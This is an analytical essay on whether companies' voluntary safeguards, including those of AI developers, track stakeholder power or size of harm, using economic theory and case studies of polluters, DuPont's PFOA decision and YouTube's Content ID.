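# Do AI Developers' Voluntary Safeguards Follow Stakeholder Power or the Size of the Harm?

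## What it would mean for safeguards to follow power or harm

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) audited the social network X. They reported 25 AI-made nude images as copyright infringements, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported another 25 as non-consensual nudity. According to the University of Michigan's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, X removed none of those in three weeks.

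Companies that build or host AI systems set many of their own limits. A developer decides which requests its chatbot refuses, whose face its image generator will not draw, and which dangers are serious enough to hold back a release. The law dictates some of these choices but leaves many to the company. Companies might base those on how much harm a product does, or on how much trouble the people it hurts can make for them. The two often go together, but the difference matters a good deal to people who suffer serious harm and have no way to hold anyone accountable.

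### Terms

A voluntary safeguard is a limit that a company puts on its own product or conduct without any law in force specifically requiring it. Many companies adopt safeguards because they expect a law or hope to prevent one, and these safeguards remain voluntary until the law takes effect. For example, removing intimate images used to be voluntary for platforms in the United States. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required them to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours of a user's report, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

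A stakeholder is any person or group that can affect a company or is affected by it. Stakeholder power is a group's ability to hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation, lost business, publicity or staff departures. People without much money can still have this power, such as engineers who might resign or bereaved parents whom newspapers quote.

The size of the harm is how many people a product hurts, how badly and how probably, whether or not they can make the company pay. This is hard to measure because harms can rank differently by deaths, victims or money, and the ranking can also depend on the probabilities assigned. In an invented example, one product kills ten people a year, a second helps fraudsters take $200 each from a million people, and a third carries a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a catastrophe that kills a million. In an ordinary year, the fraud has the most victims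 and the first product has the most deaths. The third is worst by expected deaths (the number killed times the probability), at 100 a year, but an analyst who puts its probability at one in a million gets one expected death and ranks it below the first. The ranking by money depends on the value placed on a life. The fraud costs $200 million, while ten deaths cost $100 million at $10 million per life and $300 million at $30 million per life.

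Real disputes about AI run into the same difficulty. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, described major AI companies as purportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Whether those choices followed the size of the harm depends on how much weight one gives to improbable catastrophes relative to present victims. We can therefore firmly conclude that a company protected people from the smaller harm only if the usual measures agree on which harm is smaller, or if the gap is so wide that no plausible price or probability assigned to the harms would reverse their order.

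### How a group gets a company's attention

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997) that managers rank competing claims by three attributes they perceive in the claimants: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the means to get one's way with the company. A claim is legitimate if people generally regard it as proper, and urgent if it is important to the group and can't wait. In their theory, managers give priority to groups with all three attributes. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call a group "dependent" if its claim is legitimate and urgent but it has no power. Such a group depends on somebody powerful taking up its cause or on managers acting on their own values.

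Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, defined a claim's priority by how the firm acts on it rather than by what managers perceive. They built a dataset of more than 600 actions by "secondary" stakeholders, such as campaigners, who have no direct business with the firm. A research summary from Boston College, *What drives firm response to stakeholders?*, reports that firms have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues that the public appears to consider legitimate. The second finding means that harm could still count indirectly, since the public presumably sides more readily with people who have suffered badly.

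The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why some groups have power and others do not. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if every one of them is rational and would gain. Many social scientists had previously assumed that they would. The problem arises with goods that nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying, since each person then has reason to leave the work to others. A safeguard is often such a good, because once a company blocks a type of output, everyone whom that output would have hurt benefits, including those who did nothing to bring the safeguard about.

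A member will pay for the good alone only if that member's gain exceeds the whole cost. In Olson's notation, this condition is *F* > *C*/*V*, where *V* is the good's value to the group, *C* is its cost, and *F* is the fraction of the value that the member receives. In a small group each member's fraction is large, so somebody may well meet the condition. In a group of a million almost nobody does, unless one member has an unusually big stake. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." Olson's examples of groups without a lobby included consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers, who were among the largest groups in the country.

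Two qualifications matter for AI. First, a company can sometimes write a safeguard so narrowly that it protects only the person who complained. If a film studio wins a block on its own characters, thousands of illustrators gain nothing and must start again. Second, Olson's claim holds only with other things equal, and weak groups sometimes win. Olson allowed that large groups do organise when they can force members to contribute or can offer them something separate, such as a service reserved for members. Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998) examines the American environmental laws of 1969 to 1973, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. These laws gave diffuse benefits to everyone who breathes and put significant costs on concentrated industries, the reverse of what a crude reading of Olson predicts. Some legal scholars credit a burst of public moral argument.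 Schroeder thinks self-interest could also explain the laws, though he concedes that his explanation does not show why industry failed to stop them.

### Five accounts of where safeguards go

Suppose a company faces a small harm with powerful victims and a large harm with weak ones. Which does it guard against first?

The harm account holds that safeguards go mainly where companies expect the most harm. Companies are well placed to follow this rule because they see test results and usage records before outsiders do. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, likewise assumes in his basic model that firms know the risks they create better than a regulator can. Companies also have reasons to follow the rule, since most staff do not want to hurt people and customers tend to leave dangerous products. On this account, a company protects large groups of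 people even when they have little power. If it fails to protect them, it has misjudged the danger, and better information should change its conduct without outside pressure.

According to the power account, safeguards go mainly where those affected can hurt the company, so the powerful few are protected first. This can happen without cynical managers, because the people who could stop a harm may never hear of it if nobody reports it, sues over it or writes about it. Companies can also respond to the mere prospect of a lawsuit. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. In data on toxic chemicals, they found that firms cut their releases as membership of conservation groups, their stand-in for the threat of regulation, rose. Such safeguards may be quite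 small. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when a whole industry took part.

Lawyers inside a company might favour the narrower liability account, in which safeguards follow legal exposure. Exposure tracks harm in some areas of law but not in others. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation rules on fourteen platforms, found more uniform treatment of material that the law requires platforms to remove, which it says includes child sexual exploitation, terrorism and intellectual property. The first two are grave harms as well as legal risks, so they fit several accounts. Intellectual property is stronger evidence for the liability account, because few people would consider an unlicensed song as serious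 as the other two. For the company with two harms, the liability account predicts protection for whichever group has the better legal claim. That is usually the powerful group, but a statute can give weak people a regulator who sues for them, and a famous person may have no claim at all.

On the feasibility account, companies put safeguards where violations are easy to define, detect and block, regardless of who the victims are. Software can compare an uploaded song with the original, but it can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it agreed to its publication. The company in the example therefore stops whichever harm is easier to stop. This account explains many ordinary engineering decisions, but it doesn't explain why some violations are easier to detect. Detection is easy partly because somebody paid to develop it, and a company that feared copyright suits had more reason to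 pay than one that feared nobody. Even copyright enforcement is not purely mechanical, since *SoK* notes that parody, satire and news reporting can be lawful exceptions.

Under the values account, safeguards reflect what founders and staff believe, even when acting on those beliefs hurts the company. This fits cases where two firms with similar products and the same legal exposure behave differently. But the account makes no prediction about the two harms until we know what the people in charge believe, so it can explain any outcome after the fact. It is convincing only if those beliefs were on record before the decision and acting on them put the company at a real disadvantage. It can also be hard to tell apart from the power account when staff might leave, since leaders may keep a safeguard because they share their engineers' values or because they fear the engineers' power to quit.

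### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Harm A costs 100 people $1 million each, and there is a 50% chance that the company must pay. Harm B costs a million people $1,000 each, and there is a 1% chance that the company must pay. The hypothetical company cares only about money, covers the full loss if it pays at all, and can completely prevent either harm with a $20 million safeguard.

| | Harm A | Harm B, 1% chance | Harm B, 3% chance |
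|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Company's expected bill | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Company's gain from the safeguard | $30 million | −$10 million | $10 million |

At a 1% chance, only the safeguard against Harm A pays for itself, even though it prevents $5 of harm per dollar spent and the safeguard against Harm B would prevent $50.

If the chance of paying for B rises to 3%, the safeguard against B also becomes profitable, even though the harm is no larger. The safeguard breaks even at 2%, where the expected bill equals its cost. A class action, in which one suit covers many people with the same complaint, might raise the chance that far. But if the company will fund only one safeguard, it will still choose the one against A until the chance of paying for B passes 5%.

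Olson's reasoning suggests why the odds might differ so much. Suppose a campaign costing $200,000 would be sure to win a safeguard. One victim of Harm A has $1 million at stake and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign. Each victim of Harm B has only $1,000 at stake, so none would pay for the campaign alone, even though 20 cents from each of them would cover it.

Shavell's model gives the general form. A firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

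*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *q* is the probability that someone sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*. The firm therefore takes too little care if victims may not sue or if the harm exceeds what it owns. Shavell expects missing lawsuits especially for health and environmental risks, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source or may each bear only a sliver of it. The limit on assets matters most for catastrophes: a firm worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent $1 trillion of damage than to prevent $10 billion.

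Courts can correct for a company's low chance of having to pay by raising the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To make the company's expected payment equal the harm, a court would have to double the damages for A and multiply those for B by 100.

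The example also shows how easily an observer could choose the wrong explanation. If the safeguards cost $60 million for A and $5 million for B, the same money-minded company would protect only the million people with $1,000 at stake. To the observer, this would look like concern for the larger harm.

### Which cases can tell the accounts apart

When a harm is large, its victims are powerful, the law is clear and the remedy is cheap, every explanation predicts a safeguard, so finding one doesn't show which explanation is right. A case is informative when one of these factors varies while most of the others stay the same.

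One such case is a single company that treats two groups differently. Its leaders' beliefs, its budget and its engineers' skill are the same for both, so the explanation must lie in the groups, the law or the technical task. Another is a single harm under two legal rules, as in the opening contrast. The images there were of the same kind and someone had already reported each one, so neither the size of the harm nor the difficulty of detection easily explains the difference. The third is a change in power while the harm stays constant. If a company tolerates an injury for years and then acts a few weeks after a lawsuit, the timing is evidence for the power or liability account. If it acts before anyone could have forced it to, and loses money by doing so, harm or values explain the decision better.

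Timing can mislead, though, because lawsuits also reveal harm. A suit brings out documents and testimony, so a company that adds a safeguard afterwards may be responding to what it learned about the harm as well as to legal pressure. Researchers need to establish what the company already knew, using internal reports or earlier complaints. Harm can also give the injured power, because terrible injuries attract reporters, lawyers and legislators. Even in Shavell's model, where lawsuits are uncertain, firms generally take more care when the risk is greater. Power and harm are therefore correlated across cases, and a finding that well-protected groups tend to be powerful would not by itself be evidence against the view that safeguards follow harm.

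Cases chosen because power and harm diverge can show that safeguards sometimes follow one or the other, and how that happens, but not how often. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would need a list of the safeguards that companies considered, including those they rejected and those they built quietly before anyone complained.

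## Polluters: whose health companies protected

Pollution is a good case for comparing power with harm because researchers can measure the two separately. They can estimate how many people live downwind of a smokestack and how badly the smoke hurts them, then check whether those people vote, have money or live in the same state as the officials who inspect the plant. Some studies cover a large part of an industry, so they give a better idea of how common a pattern is than a few chosen cases would.

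### Where hazardous-waste firms expanded

Commercial hazardous-waste firms take in toxic waste from other companies, and few people want to live beside their plants. Neighbours can demand compensation or make a new site slow and expensive to open. In *Politics and Social Costs*, Hamilton (1993) tested whether firms consider such opposition when they choose where to expand. Communities differ in how much they value their surroundings and in how well they organise, so the place with the least opposition may not be the place where pollution does the least damage.

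Hamilton used voter turnout to measure how readily a community would organise, as Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) explain. People can leave both voting and campaigning to others (Olson's free-rider problem), so a place where many people vote anyway probably has more people who would turn up at a public hearing. Hamilton found that firms took into account the chance that residents would organise and raise the firms' costs.

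*Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) tested this explanation against two others. One was outright discrimination by polluters or politicians. The other was that people with less income or education are willing to pay less for clean surroundings, so firms can compensate them more cheaply. Hamilton used firms' plans for 1987 to 1992, sorted by zip code. Where firms planned to add capacity, 25% of residents on average were not white, compared with 18% in areas without a net expansion. The likelihood that residents would organise against the plant best explained the firms' choices.

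This supports the power account fairly directly, but the firms may still have produced a racially unequal result. If non-white residents had less political influence because others had long kept them out of politics, a firm that only looked for neighbours unlikely to object would burden them much as a prejudiced firm would. Turnout is also a rough measure. Campbell and colleagues, who built on Hamilton's model, called it "fairly basic" and looked for a better one. People who vote more also tend to be richer and better educated, so it is hard to separate their ability to organise from their willingness to pay.

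Turnout may also influence firms through officials rather than through fear of protest. *Environmental justice do poor and minority populations face more hazards* (2014) reports that plants in counties with higher turnout faced more regulatory activity, so a firm that avoids these counties may be trying to avoid inspectors as much as residents.

### Whose lungs counted at paper mills

The economists Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian studied American pulp and paper mills from 1985 to 1997, estimating both the harm from pollution and the influence of the people who suffered it. *'Optimal' Pollution Abatement* (2002), a conference draft covering about 300 mills, tested five theories of which mills would be cleaner. The article published under the same title in 2004 covers 409 mills, and some of its results differ from the draft's.

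| Theory | Which mills should pollute less | 2002 draft | 2004 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Those where cleaning up does the most good | Held for water; wrong direction for air | Held for air and water |
| Coase theorem | Those whose neighbours would pay more for clean surroundings | Mostly held: less pollution near expensive housing | House values dropped |
| Environmental justice | Those with fewer poor and non-white neighbours | Held for the poor; reversed for non-white residents | Same |
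| Collective action | Those with politically active neighbours | Least support of the five | Partly held, where residents also favoured environmental protection |
| Transboundary externality | Those far from a border, whose pollution stays among local voters | Held for state borders | Held in the fuller model, mainly for air |

The published model separates harm from power more cleanly than most. A regulator deciding how strict to be with mill *i* adds up the benefit of cleaner air or water over everybody nearby:

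*MB*ᵢ = ∬ *α* · *S* · *E* · *ρ* d*x* d*y*

Here *ρ* is the number of people living at each point on the map, *E* is their exposure to the pollution and *S* is how sensitive they are to it. Together these describe the harm. The remaining term, *α*, is the weight the regulator gives to the people at that point. A regulator who cared only about harm would give everyone the same *α*, while one who wanted political support would give a higher *α* to people with influence.

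To estimate the harm from air pollution, Gray and Shadbegian used each mill's chimney height and the local weather to work out how much of its smoke people breathed. From this and the number of people exposed, they estimated the additional deaths, then put a dollar value on each. For water pollution, they used a model of American rivers and a survey of what people would pay for cleaner ones.

Mills did pollute less where pollution would do more harm. A mill with air benefits one standard deviation above the average, a sizeable but not extreme difference, emitted 13% less particulate matter (fine dust and soot) and 11% less sulphur dioxide. The same difference in water benefits was associated with 16% to 23% less water pollution, depending on the pollutant. Mills also emitted less particulate matter where more old people and children under six lived nearby. Old people are both vulnerable to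 pollution and likely to vote, so the result for them fits either explanation. The result for children is better evidence that harm mattered, since they can't vote, although their parents can.

But mills did not limit pollution equally for the same amount of harm. Mills near poor people polluted more. For one water pollutant, the article estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in the poverty rate cut the effect of the benefits from 13% to 5%. State borders provide a better test, because pollution is no less harmful to people on the other side. Benefits to people in another state reduced a mill's sulphur dioxide by 6%, compared with 16% for benefits overall. The reduction for people in a neighbouring state reached 13% if that state's members of Congress voted strongly for environmental laws, and disappeared if their support was weak. The differences for other pollutants were smaller,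 and for water the border results were not statistically significant.

Two results do not fit the idea that mills pollute less where their neighbours have more power. Mills with more non-white neighbours generally polluted less, in both the draft and the article, although Gray and Shadbegian had expected the opposite. Higher voter turnout was associated with more water pollution, except in states where relatively many people belonged to conservation groups. Voters near a mill may well work there, and an active electorate can use its power to protect jobs, so stakeholder power pushes a company towards a safeguard only if the people who hold that power want one.

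The changes between the two versions call for some caution. For the article, Gray and Shadbegian added mills and revised their estimates of the benefits. To account for the possibility that poor people move to dirty areas because housing there is cheap, they also predicted each mill's neighbours from the population 50 to 100 miles away, whose choice of home the mill should hardly affect. After these changes, the result for air benefits was in the expected direction and collective action looked more plausible. The findings on poor and non-white neighbours appeared in both versions, so they deserve more confidence.

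It is also unclear how much of this the mills did voluntarily. Gray and Shadbegian assume that mills cut pollution mainly because of government regulation, but their data on inspections and penalties fit the model less well than their data on emissions. Mills where cutting air pollution would bring larger benefits were cleaner, even though they faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions. Strict permits might explain this, or pressure from local people might have left inspectors with less to do. If the law was responsible, the study shows whose health the government protected and is only indirect evidence of what companies would have done on their own.

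### Which demands firms met

Companies have more freedom when a campaign group asks for something the law does not require. The roughly 600 demands that Eesley and Lenox collected all concerned environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They argue that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and firm. A local association might threaten a family-owned factory but not an oil company, and its request to clean up a spill may seem more legitimate than one to close the plant.

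The summary from Boston College reports that groups benefited from money and public legitimacy, and that firms were also more likely to agree when a group had targeted several companies at once, possibly because a firm loses less by giving way if its competitors face the same demand. This would lower the cost of a safeguard to the firm even though the harm was no larger.

None of these features measures how many people the pollution hurt. A wealthy group may campaign on the worst harms, in which case its success would also help the victims. However, a dataset of demands can include only harms that somebody has noticed. For decades, people living around a DuPont plant in West Virginia could not demand anything about the chemical in their water because they had never heard of it.

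### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. From 1951 to 2013 it released PFOA into the air, ground and drinking water around its Washington Works plant. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales reconstructed what the company knew from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits. They picked DuPont because it was a respected company, and standard theories predict that companies with a reputation to protect are the least likely to pollute like this.

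DuPont's chief toxicologist found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down and that it builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, passed on a study in which exposed rats had young with eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two of them were born with such defects. The company moved women of childbearing age out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby.

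In 1984 employees quietly sampled local tap water and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, continue with equipment to reduce the pollution, or continue without it. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they continued without the equipment and more than doubled production.

The company treated workers and neighbours very differently, even though it was dealing with the same chemical and had the same knowledge. It had set strict exposure limits for workers, and the executives heard at the meeting that exposures were below those limits. The memo of the meeting includes no discussion of a safe level for the community. The power account easily explains this difference, because workers knew that they handled PFOA and the company depended on them. But workers in the unit may have received much larger doses, and moving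 a few of them is easier than cleaning up a river valley. The costs of the company's options are clearer evidence of why it treated the two groups differently.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Health costs to neighbours | $369 million |
| Equipment to burn off the PFOA | $18.8 million |
| DuPont's later legal payments | About $100 million |

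Shapira and Zingales deliberately made a conservative estimate of health costs. They counted only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. They included medical treatment and deaths, but left out environmental damage and the suffering caused by illness. Their figures for the cost of the equipment, $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, come from DuPont's own memo. If the equipment had prevented all the harm, each dollar spent on it would have saved the neighbours about $20.

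For DuPont, the comparison was different. Shapira and Zingales assume a company that cares only about its shareholders' money. It gains *B* by polluting, and with probability *π* somebody catches it, in which case it pays legal costs *L* and loses *R* in reputation. Polluting pays if

*B* > *π* · (*L* + *R*)

*B* is the $18.8 million that DuPont saved by not buying the equipment. Its fines, settlements and related health programmes up to 2017 came to roughly $1.1 billion. But most of that was decades away in 1984, when the company could earn 9.8% a year on safe investments. At that rate, less than five cents set aside in 1984 would cover each dollar due in 2017, and the total was worth about $100 million at the time of the decision. With *R* at zero, the equipment would pay for itself only if the chance of being caught was above 18.8/100, or about 19%. If the payments had come ten years sooner,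 the threshold would have been 7.4%.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because chemical companies rarely reported their own risks. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reporting in 1991, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

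They also point out that holding DuPont to account took luck. A farming family, the Tennants, found an experienced lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Company lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a huge health study instead of sharing it out. If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

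That last calculation may underestimate the chance of being caught, because it covers only the route by which DuPont was caught, and there may have been others. Some of the lucky events also affected how much DuPont paid rather than whether anybody found out. However, the 19% threshold may also be too low, because new equipment would not have removed DuPont's liability for the 33 years it had already been polluting by 1984. If the equipment had avoided only half of the later payments, it would have been worth buying only if the chance of being caught exceeded about 38%. Reputational losses would lower the threshold. The exact figure is uncertain, but polluting was quite plausibly the profitable choice.

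When company scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects in 1991, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." Executives who were unsure of the danger and wanted to prevent harm would presumably have tried to find out more. This weakens a possible defense of the harm account, that the executives simply misjudged the danger. However, the 1984 memo did record a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not prove a conscious decision to hurt people.

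### Why nobody stopped it sooner

DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but the company did not act as a simple version of the liability account predicts, because victims can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The Tennants became suspicious in the 1990s only because their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Chemical companies could also pay individual victims more in return for silence, which kept other victims from learning anything. DuPont's largest settlement, $670 million for about 3,500 people, came in 2017.

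Regulators did not know much more. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, largely exempted chemicals already on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency could demand tests or impose limits only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held most of that evidence. The company reported PFOA under several names. Its original safety guideline for the community was one part per billion in water, but after tests found more than that, a team that DuPont and the state regulator jointly appointed raised the acceptable level to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm DuPont hired to carry it out.

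The threat to DuPont's reputation was weak for similar reasons. National newspapers began covering the story in 2003, after 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed the other ten. Near the plant, where DuPont was a major employer and advertiser, people shunned the Tennants at church and local journalists avoided the subject. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters companies from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and only probable.

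The neighbours won large settlements once they had documents, a lawyer and a usable law, so they were not inherently powerless. In 1984 they lacked information, which DuPont controlled. This somewhat complicates the explanation based on power, because a company can influence how much power its victims have. DuPont's control of information also explains why one informed insider can matter so much. A 3M employee reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator, and 3M then announced that it would stop making it. DuPont, whose employees had not gone to the regulator, began producing its own.

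### Responsible Care

DuPont also belonged to the trade association behind the chemical industry's best-known voluntary code. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared stricter laws. At the end of the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main lobby, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. For more than a decade, the programme did not require outside audits and had no real penalties for members that ignored it.

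Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit penalties. A company can benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others, which is Olson's free-rider problem, here among the polluters.

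Comparing members with non-members could mislead if companies joined because they expected their pollution to be hard to reduce. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it.

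But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. An explosion is visible at once and easy to trace to a company, and it destroys that company's property and endangers its workers. Slow emissions cost the company much less and leave their victims unsure whom to blame. The power and liability accounts both predict this difference, although accidents may also have been easier to prevent than emissions.

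In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring its members to obtain certification from independent auditors. The auditors checked whether a company had procedures for finding and managing its risks, which made it harder to join and do nothing. Certification covers these procedures but does not limit emissions, so a company can pass the audit without much reducing the pollution its neighbours breathe.

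## YouTube's copyright filter and who may use it

Copyright owners are better placed than DuPont's neighbours were. A film studio can find copies of its films by searching YouTube, and it has a strong legal claim. A small record label has the same legal rights and suffers the same kind of loss, so if YouTube protects the studio better, the difference may come from the studio's power.

### The law behind takedown

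Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. Someone defamed in a YouTube video can usually sue whoever posted it, but not YouTube. Congress left intellectual property out of this protection, so the owner of a pirated film can sue the platform as well.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives platforms that store users' material a safe harbour, which means they owe no damages for infringing copies if they meet certain conditions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set out these conditions in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). A platform must remove infringing copies quickly once it receives a valid notice or learns of them itself. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

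The procedure, called notice and takedown, begins when an owner sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the copy. The sender must state, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the owner. After the platform removes the copy, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material unless the owner goes to court within about two weeks.

Losing the safe harbour can be very expensive because copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving what they lost. These damages are $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube for over $1 billion, it listed 63,497 clips. Several clips may come from one work, but at the top rate, fewer than 7,000 works would be enough to reach $1 billion. A platform risks much less by removing too much, because the DMCA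 also protects it from uploaders' claims when it takes material down in good faith.

However, the DMCA does not require platforms to look for infringing copies, and its safe harbour explicitly does not depend on monitoring.

### How YouTube came to build a filter

At first, YouTube's founders thought about copyright much as the power account predicts. In August 2005, when the site was six months old, Chad Hurley worried about a CNN clip. Steve Chen replied that the worst outcome was that "someone with power" at CNN might see it, CNN's lawyers would write two weeks later, and YouTube would take it down. Jawed Karim agreed that they could remove it "once we're bigger and better known." By March 2006, Karim was more cautious. He noted that the law did not require monitoring, but thought YouTube would benefit from removing blatantly illegal clips that were "likely to attract criticism."

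Google bought YouTube in November 2006 for $1.65 billion, so copyright owners could now sue a much richer company. In February 2007 Google licensed software from Audible Magic to recognise music, according to Dilanchian's *Beware of Google bearing copyright tips*. Viacom sued on 13 March. On 15 October Google announced a tool for recognising video, which became Content ID, and said the tool went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities," as Needle (2007) reported in *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* Nine media companies, including Disney and Time Warner, had helped test it, according to Advanced Television's *VI to clean up YouTube* (2007).

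YouTube introduced the video filter seven months after Viacom sued, but the music filter came before the lawsuit. Seven months is also a short time to build and test such a system, so work on the video filter may have started before the lawsuit too. The general threat of lawsuits probably mattered more than this one. Public Knowledge (2007), an internet users' rights group, complained that the entertainment industry had pressured Google into spending millions of dollars on a filter that could restrict lawful videos.

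Owners also had bargaining power because YouTube wanted to license their works. All four major record companies signed licensing deals with it, and Google offered Viacom $592 million in guaranteed income for a licence soon after the suit began, according to Complete Music Update. A Google executive, in turn, suggested threatening to change the company's copyright policy to get owners to sign, according to an internal message that eWeek quoted from Viacom's court papers. The plaintiffs alleged that YouTube had withheld the music filter from owners who would not license their works, but YouTube denied this in court.

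YouTube eventually won in the trial court. In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2013), the judge ruled that copyright owners had to identify infringing copies themselves. The judge thought this was workable because Viacom had sent notices for about 100,000 videos in 2007 and YouTube had removed them by the next business day.

England's Premier League and other copyright owners, who sued alongside Viacom, complained that YouTube let only selected "partners" use its matching tools. The Second Circuit appeals court had already held that YouTube could restrict access without losing the safe harbour. In the United States, then, both the filter and the choice of who may use it are voluntary. But in the European Union, a 2019 directive requires large platforms to make "best efforts" to keep out works that their owners have identified.

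### How Content ID works

A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or a film. YouTube's filter, Content ID, reduces the file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with every new upload. If part of an upload matches, Content ID claims the video and applies the rule the owner chose in advance. The owner can block the video, track its viewing figures, or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue.

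Copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue from videos in over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion from claimed videos. YouTube also earns money because these videos stay online and continue to carry advertisements. Fear of lawsuits may explain why YouTube built the filter, but this income gives it another reason to keep it. Few other safeguards earn money for both the company and the people they protect.

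### What large and small owners get

YouTube offers everyone else less powerful tools. The figures below are for 2025 unless marked otherwise. The 2023 figures come from YouTube's report on the second half of that year.

| | Public webform | Copyright Match Tool | Content ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone with an account | Creators who earn money on YouTube, and people who have sent a valid removal request | Approved studios, labels and service providers |
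| Accounts with access | Billions (2023) | About 3.1 million (2023) | 7,626 |
| Accounts that used it | 295,531 | 173,338 | 4,454 |
| Helps prevent matching videos from being uploaded again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the owner possible copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collects advertising revenue for the owner automatically | No | No | Yes |
| Share of actions that uploaders contested | 9.9% | 1.8% (2023) | 0.51% |

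The 4,454 active users of Content ID made 2.5 billion claims, or 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. They averaged about 560,000 claims each, compared with roughly nine removals per webform user.

These numbers alone do not prove favouritism. YouTube says it chooses an owner's tools partly by how much of that owner's work appears on the site. Users mostly copy hit songs and new films, so the largest owners may also lose the most money, and under the harm account they would also get the best tool. But YouTube also considers whether an owner has the staff to run the tool, which depends on the owner's resources and has little to do with how much copying harms the owner.

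A company could also favour large owners simply because they are cheaper to serve. If YouTube spent $1,000 checking each new owner (an invented figure), the check would cost it less than a fifth of a cent per claim for the average Content ID user and about $110 per removal for the average webform user.

YouTube's main defence is that open access would invite abuse. A false request through the webform affects one or a few videos, whereas a single bad reference file can affect thousands. In one case a news channel submitted NASA's Mars rover footage, which anyone may use, and ended up making claims against other channels that showed it, including NASA's. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of webform requests were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools.

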